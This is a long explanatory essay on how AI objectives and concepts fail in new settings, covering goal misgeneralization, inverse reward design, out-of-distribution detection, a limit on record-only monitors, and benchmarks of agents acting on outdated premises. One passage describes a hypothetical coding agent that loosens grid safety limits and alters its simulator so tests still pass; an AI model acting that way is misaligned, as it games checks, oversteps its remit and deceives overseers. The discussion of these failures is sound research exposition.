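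Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, calls this kind of failure model splintering. It occurs when concepts that worked in one setting fail in another because features that used to go together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. Doctors once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police system that used the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who had in fact recovered.

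Franklin and colleagues argue that nearly all concepts outside mathematics are labels for bundles of correlated features. When a concept that is part of an objective breaks down, they call this value splintering. Their proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, extends the concept to the new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. A commenter on a post in which Armstrong and Gorman defined these terms asked how splintering differed from underspecification, the established term for data that several models fit equally well. The two overlap a great deal. If two concepts agree on every training example, a model that learned either one will score perfectly, and no test on similar examples can show which it learned.

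Researchers have studied this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and lava on the way to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a program learned the game by trial and error, receiving a reward only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so going to the right end earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still played well, but it tended to run past the coin to the end of the level.

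In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the intended goal with ACE, Aligned AI's algorithm for concept extrapolation. Their program explored 50 levels in which the coin had moved, saving images of the screen but receiving no reward. From these images, ACE produced two candidate goals that both fitted the original levels. A person then looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the image that showed the right goal. The program practised briefly with the chosen goal before the researchers tested it on 50,000 new levels.

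| Program | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, pursuing the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often a program reaches the coin only because the coin is on its way. Standard training did hardly better. ACE's advantage may come partly from practice in levels with moved coins, which the standard program did not have, and the company that ran the test owns the method. But the researchers also saw ACE's program turn back for a coin in a level where the standard program stayed at the right-hand wall, jumping up and down. By choosing between two images, the person supplied one bit of information that the original levels could not have provided.

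More varied training is a simpler solution when developers can foresee the change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the program to find them anywhere. But a developer has to suspect that the coin might not always be at the end of the level.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a later version of the algorithm finds its candidates when classifying images or text. It trains two classifiers to match the labels on the original data. It then finds the unlabelled examples from the new setting on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. A few new labels then show which classifier has the intended concept. *Diversify and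 Disambiguate* (Lee and colleagues) uses a similar two-stage method.

ACE depends on an assumption about how often the two concepts disagree in the new setting. Daniels and colleagues tested this on six datasets. A version that assumed disagreement on at least half of the examples did best when that was true and poorly when disagreement was rarer. They also propose a way to estimate the rate without labels, but it still requires examples from the new setting, which a hospital did not have before its first Covid patients arrived.

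### Ontological crises

Both candidate goals in CoinRun refer to things visible on the screen. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a harder case, in which an agent's goal refers to things that are missing from its new model of the world. De Blanc calls the set of states and objects in a model its ontology. In his example, an agent with a model based on classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and the programmer has defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in it at all. The agent can then predict the world better, but its goal gives it no way to score the outcomes it predicts.

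Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the readings have the same format under any model. De Blanc rejects this because a reading is only a proxy for the state of the world, and an agent might raise its score by manipulating the sensor.

He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state *s* of the new model, a translation φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state *t* of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that it might correspond to:

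U_new(*s*) = Σ over *t* of φ(*t* | *s*) U_old(*t*)

To find φ, de Blanc's program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give about the same prediction as the first model does. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

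De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's old model of the corridor has four cells, and its new one has five. The agent can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation the program found in ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end of the new corridor therefore has a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would expect.

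The same translation could have gone wrong if the programmer had wanted the agent to stand in the third of the four cells. The fourth cell of the new corridor would then have a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the programmer meant "next to the right-hand end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left". These were the same place in the old corridor, and neither model's structure shows which one the programmer meant.

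De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and presented it as a starting point for work on the question. A later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), applies a related idea to large trained models. Part of its analysis assumes that a linear formula can translate a very capable model's internal representation into the concepts a person uses, which would let people evaluate the model's behaviour in their own terms.

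### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argued in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a system should treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret that evidence in light of the setting the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours speed and penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through.

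The method describes each route by its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. A reward is a list of weights, one per feature, and the total for a route is the weighted sum. The method then assumes that designers tend to state rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the setting they have in mind. Call that setting M, the weights Alice wrote w_stated and the weights she really wants w_true. Let φ now stand for the average features of the routes that the robot would take in M if it followed w_stated. Then:

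P(w_stated | w_true, M) ∝ exp(β w_true · φ)

The number β expresses how good a designer Alice is. At zero, she picks rewards at random. The higher it is, the more likely she is to state a reward that works well in M. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she stated:

P(w_true | w_stated, M) ∝ P(w_true) × exp(β w_true · φ) / Z(w_true)

Here P(w_true) is the probability of w_true before anyone sees the stated reward, and Z(w_true) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice might have stated, each with its own φ.

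There is no lava in M, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever reward Alice might have stated. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z, and her stated reward is no evidence about that weight. If lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely afterwards, while the weights on dirt and grass become more certain.

The robot still needs a rule for using these probabilities. If it maximises the average reward, it will give lava a weight of zero and drive through, just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the average discards the uncertainty the method was designed to find. Their robot instead plans for the worst case by drawing a sample of plausible rewards and scoring each step of a route by the least favourable one. Here that gives lava −10, so the robot goes round. But it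 would also avoid something new and good, such as a pot of gold that Alice had not expected.

They tested the method on small grid maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even without a lava detector and with only 50 raw measurements for each square. The task became much harder when a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target before the robot used the data, because the classifier could label lava as the target. In another test, the readings from two sensors matched for every square in training but differed for lava, which one classed as grass and the other as the target. The robot went to the target that both sensors classed as the target.

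Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to making the method useful. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea and noted that the true reward need not be among the options the designer chooses from, so a simple stated reward can be evidence about a more complicated true one.

Today's language models usually get their rewards from a separate reward model that learns from people's choices between answers, but this model only approximates what people want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses how much true reward a language model loses when developers optimise it for such an approximation, and explains why combining several reward models reduces the loss. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also tries to protect against errors in a stated reward,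 and describes checking whether a reward captures the designer's intent as still far from trivial.

### Could a complete objective cover every context?

One objection is that the sepsis alert's objective is only incomplete. The hospital could make the penalty for a false alarm depend on how many nurses are on shift and give the system the rota, and the threshold would then adjust automatically. More generally, an objective that scored every possible state of the world would never need changing, because it would already cover any new context.

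This is correct in principle, and it is good advice for changes that people can foresee. But the work grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is a nursing shortage or whether intensive care is full, produce 1,048,576 combinations. Designers can score many of them at once if they know which conditions act independently. They also need an input for every condition and concepts that keep their meaning in every combination. Before heart surgery existed, for example, nobody could have written a definition of death that allowed for it.

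Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable system. In their simplest case, every outcome is either acceptable or unacceptable, and a fraction *q* of outcomes are acceptable. The designer does not know which outcomes the system will be able to bring about, and each has a probability *a* of being attainable. For the result to be acceptable with probability *v*, where *v* is greater than *q*, the objective must contain at least this many bits:

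(1/*a*) × [ *v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*)) ]

The expression in square brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. The factor 1/*a* is needed because that outcome may be unattainable, so the objective must include many alternatives. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and the designer wants 99% safety. The limit is then about 10 billion bits. A person's choice between two options provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 10 billion such choices, unless the designer had another source of information about what they want.

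If an outcome had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable, the limit would be only about 10,000 bits. The argument therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula measures the information needed to find an acceptable outcome, which is much less than a full description if acceptable outcomes are fairly common. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas people routinely generalise. A second theorem allows generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, though not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the limit would remain very high.

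In their example, which does not depend on the exact numbers, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer can forbid both actions after discovering them, but cannot list every other such action in advance.

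Marklund and colleagues see two ways to reduce the risk. One is to limit how hard the system optimises, which can make even a crude objective useful but gives up some of the benefit. The other is to keep updating the objective during use, by letting people comment on what the system does, having the system ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or letting it learn from its surroundings what people want.

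The sepsis alert shows how a system can benefit from remaining uncertain about its objective. Suppose it considers the penalty for a false alarm equally likely to be 1 or 3 points. For a patient with a 0.15 probability of sepsis, the average penalty is 0.85 × 2 = 1.70 for an alert and 1.35 for silence, so without more information the system should stay silent. If it can first ask the nurse in charge about staffing, it will alert when staffing is normal, for a penalty of 0.85, and stay silent when the ward is short-staffed, for a penalty of 1.35. The average falls to 1.10, so asking is worth up to 0.25 points. A system whose objective fixes the penalty at 1 would calculate that asking is worth nothing, because no answer could change its decision.

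Somebody still has to choose which possibilities the system considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot work well unless the rewards it considers include a good approximation to the true one. If the alert considers only false-alarm costs of 1 and 3, and the ward becomes so short of staff that the real cost is 20, the threshold should be 20/29, or about 0.69. The system would keep prompting people to choose between 1 and 3, and neither answer would produce that threshold.

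## Why a system may not notice what its model leaves out

An alert that considers only false-alarm costs of 1 and 3 gives those two costs probabilities that add up to 1, even when the real cost is 20. Predictions work the same way. A system's probabilities are conditional on its model, and the system shares them out among the outcomes that the model contains. If *Y*_M is the set of outcomes in model M, then:

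Σ over *y* in *Y*_M of P(*y* | *x*, M) = 1

The model gives zero probability to any outcome outside *Y*_M. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by a number that reflects the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, encountered this problem while studying insects in freshwater streams, where the mix of insects shows which pollutants have been in the water. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a program that sorted photographs of specimens into 54 kinds with about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and samples also contain leaves and rubbish. The program could only assign one of its 54 labels, even to a leaf or an unfamiliar insect. The team estimated that a check for unfamiliar specimens would miss a fifth of them if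 it wrongly rejected a fifth of the familiar ones. They considered the program unusable until unfamiliar specimens could be detected more reliably.

Such labels can come with high confidence. A neural network that sorts images usually computes a raw score ℓ_k, called a logit, for each class *k*, and converts the logits into probabilities:

P(*k* | *x*) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ over *j* of exp(ℓ_j)

With three classes and logits of 5, 1 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 96%. Logits of 15, 11 and 11 also give 96%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. So a leaf that only slightly resembles one kind of insect, and resembles the others even less, can get as confident a label as a sharp photograph of that insect.

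Rejecting the inputs a system is unsure about will not remove the unknown ones, because the system may be sure about those. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, summarizes this as "uncertain is not unknown". In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues trace confident errors to incomplete models, typically where the training data do not match the cases in use. Since the model's confidence does not reveal these errors, their method requests correct labels from an outside source. It groups cases by their features and the model's confidence, then divides its requests between new groups and those where it has already found errors.

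### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and small worlds

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) separates known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is an uncertainty that the computer can reason about explicitly, such as whether a patient has sepsis. An unknown unknown is an aspect of the world that the system does not model, though people may know it well. Everyone on a ward may know that flu is going round and that four nurses are off sick, while a sepsis alert has no input for either. An overseer can supply such facts, but neither the overseer nor the designer can list things that nobody has thought of yet.

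Dietterich gives two reasons why developers do not simply build a complete model. One is that nobody can write down everything that might matter. The other comes from the theory of machine learning, which he summarises in a rough formula:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

By this rule, a model ten times as complex needs ten times as much data to reach the same error rate. A hospital that tried to model everything about its patients would predict sepsis less accurately from the records it has.

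The statistician Leonard Savage had faced the same difficulty in a theory of rational choice, first published in 1954. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, calls a deliberately simplified decision problem a small world. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen can treat that egg as the whole world, with two states, good and rotten. Each corresponds to 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the full dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may also be good or rotten. The small world ignores the differences between those states without ruling any of them out.

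This omission differs from the one in the insect program, which left out most species and so gave them no probability. The sepsis alert includes a feverish patient with a new virus, but groups that patient with everyone else who has the same record.

Small worlds simplify the value of outcomes too. Savage imagines a man, Jones, choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The simple analysis treats these as three definite enjoyments. But the convertible is more fragile, and worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money. Similarly, how much harm a needless alert does depends on how many nurses are at work, which is outside the alert's small world.

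Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. He called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life in advance for every possible state of the world, and concluded that people have to confine the method to artificially small problems. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that later economists apply Savage's theory everywhere, and he applies Savage's words to this slightly different practice.

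Binmore argues that updating by Bayes' rule makes sense for someone who has already worked out what every possible piece of news would imply. Someone who receives news they had never thought through should think again, and may reasonably end up with beliefs that Bayes' rule would not have produced. A system that only updates its probabilities skips this rethinking. Binmore also says there is no formal model of how people should divide their limited thinking between such possibilities.

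### The frame and qualification problems

Researchers who tried to give computers common sense through logic had similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the term to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of the approach. Suppose a program starts with a red object in a house and has two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. The program paints the object blue and moves it to the garden. It can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

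The frame problem is how to avoid writing a separate rule for everything an action does not change. With 20 actions and 50 properties, a programmer would need nearly 1,000 such rules. The obvious alternative is to assume by default that nothing changes without a reason. Classical logic cannot express this default, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. The conclusion that an object kept its color, for example, has to be withdrawn if somebody moved it into a pot of paint. Researchers developed other logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

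The qualification problem concerns what must be true before an action will work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Someone can always add another condition to the list. Dietterich mentions another famous condition, that a car will start only if there is no potato in the tail pipe.

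McCarthy also imagined giving someone a puzzle about getting six people across a river in a boat that holds two. The person raises possibilities that the puzzle's wording does not rule out. He first suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. When told the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak or a sea monster may swallow it.

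McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. If no fact implies a leak, the program concludes that the boat is usable, and it withdraws that conclusion if someone later mentions a leak. This assumption is safe by convention in a puzzle, but on a real riverbank it is a conjecture that holds only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Circumscription allows a program to act without a complete list of obstacles, but it does not identify the missing ones.

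Some people suggested giving the bridge a low probability instead. McCarthy replied that we usually settle on the normal interpretation before bridges and sea monsters occur to us. They are therefore missing from the possibilities we assign probabilities to, however well we estimate those probabilities.

Philosophers later used "frame problem" for a much wider question, how anything can tell what is relevant without first considering everything. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophical objections under this name as only superficially related to the original problem. The encyclopedia illustrates the wider question with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The relevant result is that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning. Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because a robot would have to recognise the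 context from its relevant features, and deciding which features are relevant requires a broader context.

Faster search does not solve this problem. A search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to think of combining them. One reply is that people also overlook things, and that any reasoner with limited time has to stop somewhere. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, answered that this does not explain where to stop. The question does not arise for the sepsis alert, because its developers decided what was relevant when they chose its inputs.

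### A limit on internal checking

A hospital or company might add a monitor that reads everything the system records and reports when the system no longer serves its goal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a limit on what such a monitor can do. Their "record" includes every input, internal state, output and log that the system can read. A possible run is one that the stated assumptions about the system's use allow. The proof of their Proposition 1 is short:

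1. Suppose that two possible runs, A and B, leave exactly the same record, but only A still serves the goal.
2. A monitor that reads only the record has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict.
3. If the verdict is that the system still serves the goal, the monitor is wrong about B. If the verdict is that it does not, the monitor is wrong about A.
4. No such monitor can therefore be right about both.

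Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, because each of them gives the same verdict on A as on B, and so does any rule for combining their verdicts.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a reference in a paper's bibliography. It has authors, a title, a journal and a year, and it looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. A reader can quickly find out by searching the literature, but not by reading the bibliography more carefully. In another of their examples, a programmer asks a coding agent to update a particular service, which the agent can reach only through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service that returns the same responses, the agent's logs will look correct.

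The sepsis alert can also produce such pairs. The same patient record triggers the same alert on a fully staffed night and a short-staffed one, but the alert may serve the hospital's purpose only on the fully staffed night.

The proof assumes nothing about how clever the monitor is, so it also applies to more capable monitors. It does depend on step 1, and Li and colleagues say that somebody must establish for each deployment that such a pair of runs can really occur. They also prove when extra information is enough. It must ensure that no two possible runs match in both the record and the extra information but differ in the verdict. The staff rota, for instance, would distinguish the two nights but not a patient with a new virus from one with a bacterial infection.

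Although Proposition 1 rules out a monitor that is right about every possible run, a statistical monitor that is right about most runs can still be valuable. But a high rate of correct verdicts proves little by itself. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist. A program that approved every paper would be right 99.6% of the time and catch none of the papers with these citations. To find out whether a better program catches them, someone has to check a sample of its verdicts against the literature.

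The outside evidence does not have to come from a person. A library database can confirm a citation, and a person who reads only the record is no better placed to do so than a program. The paper's subtitle calls human judgement a "structural requirement", but that claim is about who may set and revise a system's goals. It rests on the premise that the system serves human purposes, and Proposition 1 would hold without that premise.

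### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Some systems check whether an input resembles their training data before they answer. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) sorts the methods into four families. The first uses the logits, for instance by treating an input as unfamiliar if even its highest logit is low. The second measures how far the input's features lie from those of known examples. The third reconstructs the input and measures the error, and the fourth generates artificial unfamiliar examples for training. Dietterich describes an early case of reconstruction, a self-driving van from the 1990s. Its network predicted both the steering angle and the camera image it had just received. A poor image prediction suggested that the steering angle was unreliable too.

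*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model, COMPOSER, with such a check. The model first condenses a patient's measurements and their timing into a shorter list of numbers. It then compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the match is close enough, COMPOSER computes a risk score; otherwise it returns "indeterminate".

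The comparison uses conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new case by how strange it is. In the standard version, with *n* stored examples, the new case gets the value:

*p* = (number of stored examples at least as strange as the new case + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If 8 of 999 stored examples are at least as strange as the new case, *p* is 9/1,000, or 0.9%. With a cut-off of 5%, the system would reject the case. It would also reject about 5% of new cases that come from the same population as the stored ones.

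Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments in two American health systems. Across more than six million predictions, it labeled as "indeterminate" about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% of predictions for patients with it. In the median group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction rejected in the period before sepsis, which left them without a score.

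In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER raised about 0.9 false alarms an hour for every 20 patients, compared with 5.9 for a simpler neural network with the same inputs. The detector may not explain the whole difference, because COMPOSER also handles missing data differently. The share of alerts that were correct was almost the same, at 24.3% and 23.0%. Unless the two measures count alerts differently, COMPOSER must also have raised far fewer correct alerts.

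Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is less clear what a doctor should do with an "indeterminate" answer. They suggest separating cases with many missing measurements, where staff could order more tests, from other indeterminate cases. They also propose that a hospital track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate answers and review the model if that share changes.

### Which changes a detector can catch

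A detector of this kind uses only the input *x*, so it can flag an unusual *x*, but its output stays the same when an ordinary *x* has acquired a new meaning. This is a case of Proposition 1 in which the record is the patient's data.

| Change | The patient's data | Likely response of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory fault leaves most blood results blank | unusual | rejects the case |
| The hospital admits a kind of patient absent from the old data | often unusual | rejects many of the cases |
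| Staff start taking a harmless measurement far more often | perhaps unusual | may reject cases the model would have scored correctly |
| A new virus causes fevers that look like bacterial sepsis | ordinary | accepts the case |
| Half the nurses fall ill, so false alarms cost more | unchanged | accepts the case |

COMPOSER's test on later patients ended in February 2020, just before the first wave of Covid-19, so it does not show how the model would have handled that change.

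Detectors also miss many unusual inputs. Dietterich reports an experiment with a network trained on 80 classes of small images and tested on 20 new ones. The researchers measured how well each detector distinguished new classes from known ones. Two detectors based on the network's learned features scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. The network's highest probability scored 0.67, and its highest logit scored 0.72. The logits retain the overall strength of the network's response, which is lost when the network converts them into probabilities. In later tests with better-trained networks and other images, the highest logit scored between 0.73 and 0.91.

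Dietterich argues that these networks detect "the absence of familiarity" rather than novelty. A network that has never been trained on elephants gives a low score to a picture of one because few of its learned features respond, and the trunk and tusks contribute nothing. To test this, he and a colleague blurred the object in each picture and measured which features changed. Most of the score came from features that respond to familiar parts of an object. A network trained on elephants would therefore accept an elephant with wings, because the wings would not affect its score. It might also reject an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

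Newer work reaches similar conclusions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors test whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from a different distribution from the training data. Where the two differ, the errors are irreducible, because a model trained only on familiar data usually cannot learn which features would distinguish it from unfamiliar data. *CORE* (2026) points out that methods based on logits miss any unfamiliar input that produces a confident answer. It therefore separates the part of the features that the final layer uses from the part it ignores, and scores both. This could help with the elephant's wings if some feature responds to them, but not with the virus or the nurses, because the input contains no trace of either change.

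### Systems that already know about the world

Much of this argument seems not to apply to large language models. Dietterich suggests that they can represent nearly everything people know about, though what they have learned may be unreliable. A language model can list many ways a boat might fail, such as broken oars, leaks and missing rowlocks. It may also recognise a well-known citation without searching for it, because its training data included the literature.

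A language model lacks facts that are newer than its training or that only people on the spot know, such as who is on shift tonight, unless somebody supplies them or it looks them up. It already has much of the other relevant knowledge but may not use it. For example, it might correctly explain, if asked, why a fever is weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis during a Covid outbreak. If told to score a thousand records from that outbreak for sepsis, it might still give every fever its usual weight.

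## How current AI systems behave when a task's premises are false or out of date

An agent built on a language model isn't limited to a fixed list of inputs. With suitable tools it can open files, search the web, query a database or ask questions, so it could find out about a virus outbreak or a shortage of nurses, which the sepsis alert could not. But its instructions rest on premises, or assumptions about the situation. Someone who asks an agent to buy the cheapest ticket for a flight, for example, assumes that prices will hold until it pays. A premise may be false from the start or become false while the agent is working, and unless the agent checks, it will keep solving the problem as it was given.

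An AI system could often check easily whether its premises still hold. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes database queries. After somebody renames the database's columns, the agent keeps using the old names because it does not recheck the layout. Some of its queries fail with an error, but others run and return wrong results.

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how often models make such mistakes. In STALE, a fact about the user changes; in STT-Arena, the surroundings change; and in INTENTFLUX, what the user wants changes.

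### Facts that go out of date

For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft 400 scenarios, which human experts reviewed and edited. In one, a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover, but never tells the assistant that the cycling has stopped. The researchers placed both conversations among unrelated ones in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (pieces of words).

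The study then tested each model with three kinds of prompt. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycled to work. The second was a request that took the old fact for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was a request that mentioned neither fact but depended on the new one, such as a commuting plan for the week.

In some scenarios, both statements are about the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In others, like the cycling one, the new statement is about something else and only indirectly makes the old fact out of date. Each cell below gives the score for changes to the same fact, then the score for indirect changes.

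| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Request that depends on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

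Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine language models. Given the same history each time, it usually recognised the change when asked about it, but usually went along with a request that ignored it. Its score fell from 92% in the first case to 30% in the second. Some answers marked wrong are defensible, since a person with a broken leg may still want to look after their bike, but that can hardly explain so large a fall.

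Giving a model a separate memory did not solve the problem. LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves facts from past conversations, found the newer fact for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old one, but the final answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. LightMem usually ranked the old fact first because it more closely resembled the request. For example, a request about cycling resembles a stored sentence about cycling more than one about a broken leg.

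CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers, checks for outdated facts before any request arrives. After each new conversation, a language model reviews the stored facts that the conversation might affect, including facts on related subjects, and later answers can rely only on those it marks as current. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, scored higher overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro, though on a benchmark that CUPMEM's designers had built. It still did much worse than Gemini on requests that depended on the new fact without mentioning it.

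### Surroundings that change during a task

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 227 tasks in simulated environments. Partway through each task, a trigger changes something in the environment, such as raising a price or closing a route. The agent has to notice the change, make a new plan and complete the task. In some cases the change makes the task impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

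Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.39% of the tasks on a single attempt. DeepSeek V3.2, the best model with openly available weights, completed 32.16%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B completed about 5%. When three of the models had eight attempts at each task and one success was enough, the best of the three still completed less than 50% of them.

These figures do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Hui and colleagues kept only tasks in which the change defeats the original plan. But the changes did make the tasks harder, since all four models that were also tested without them did better. The four also ranked differently without the changes, so the model that does best in stable conditions may not be the one that handles change best.

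Researchers compared successful and failed runs and identified three common mistakes. Some agents kept acting on the old state of the world, for instance by repeatedly trying a closed route. Some saw that an action had failed but misread the cause, treating a regulatory restriction as a technical fault. Others adapted but stopped too early. One moved resources to where they were needed but never checked whether they met the full demand.

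Training can reduce these mistakes. Hui and colleagues edited examples of successful runs so that the agent diagnosed each failure, rechecked the environment before continuing and verified the result at the end. They trained a small model on these examples, then trained it further by having it attempt similar tasks. Its score rose from 10.57% to 27.17%, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from what models are usually trained on, not only from their size.

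### Users who change their minds

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes INTENTFLUX, which turns tasks that already had a scoring method, such as programming problems, arithmetic and database queries, into conversations. In each conversation, a simulated user adds requirements, replaces some and withdraws others. For example, a user might ask for a program in one language and later switch to another. The user's final requirements match the original task exactly, so the original scoring still applies. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

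On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.476 out of 1 in conversations with few revisions and 0.384 in conversations with many. The conversations with many revisions were also much longer, averaging 37 turns compared with 13. To test whether length caused the lower score, the researchers ran 125 tasks in three forms.

| Form of the task | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |
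| The final request first, then many turns that change nothing | 0.734 |
| A conversation with the same number of turns, in which the request changes | 0.469 |

The extra turns lowered scores by 0.044, and the changes lowered them by another 0.265. All eight models in the main comparison got between 58% and 64% of the tasks fully right when the request came in a single message, but between 18% and 26% in conversations with many revisions.

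Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve the performance of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, which had scored 0.367 on conversations of medium difficulty. Two existing programs that summarise or compact long conversations made little difference, with scores of 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can preserve both the old requirement and its replacement, so the model still has to work out which applies. A program that kept an explicit list of current requirements raised the score to 0.467.

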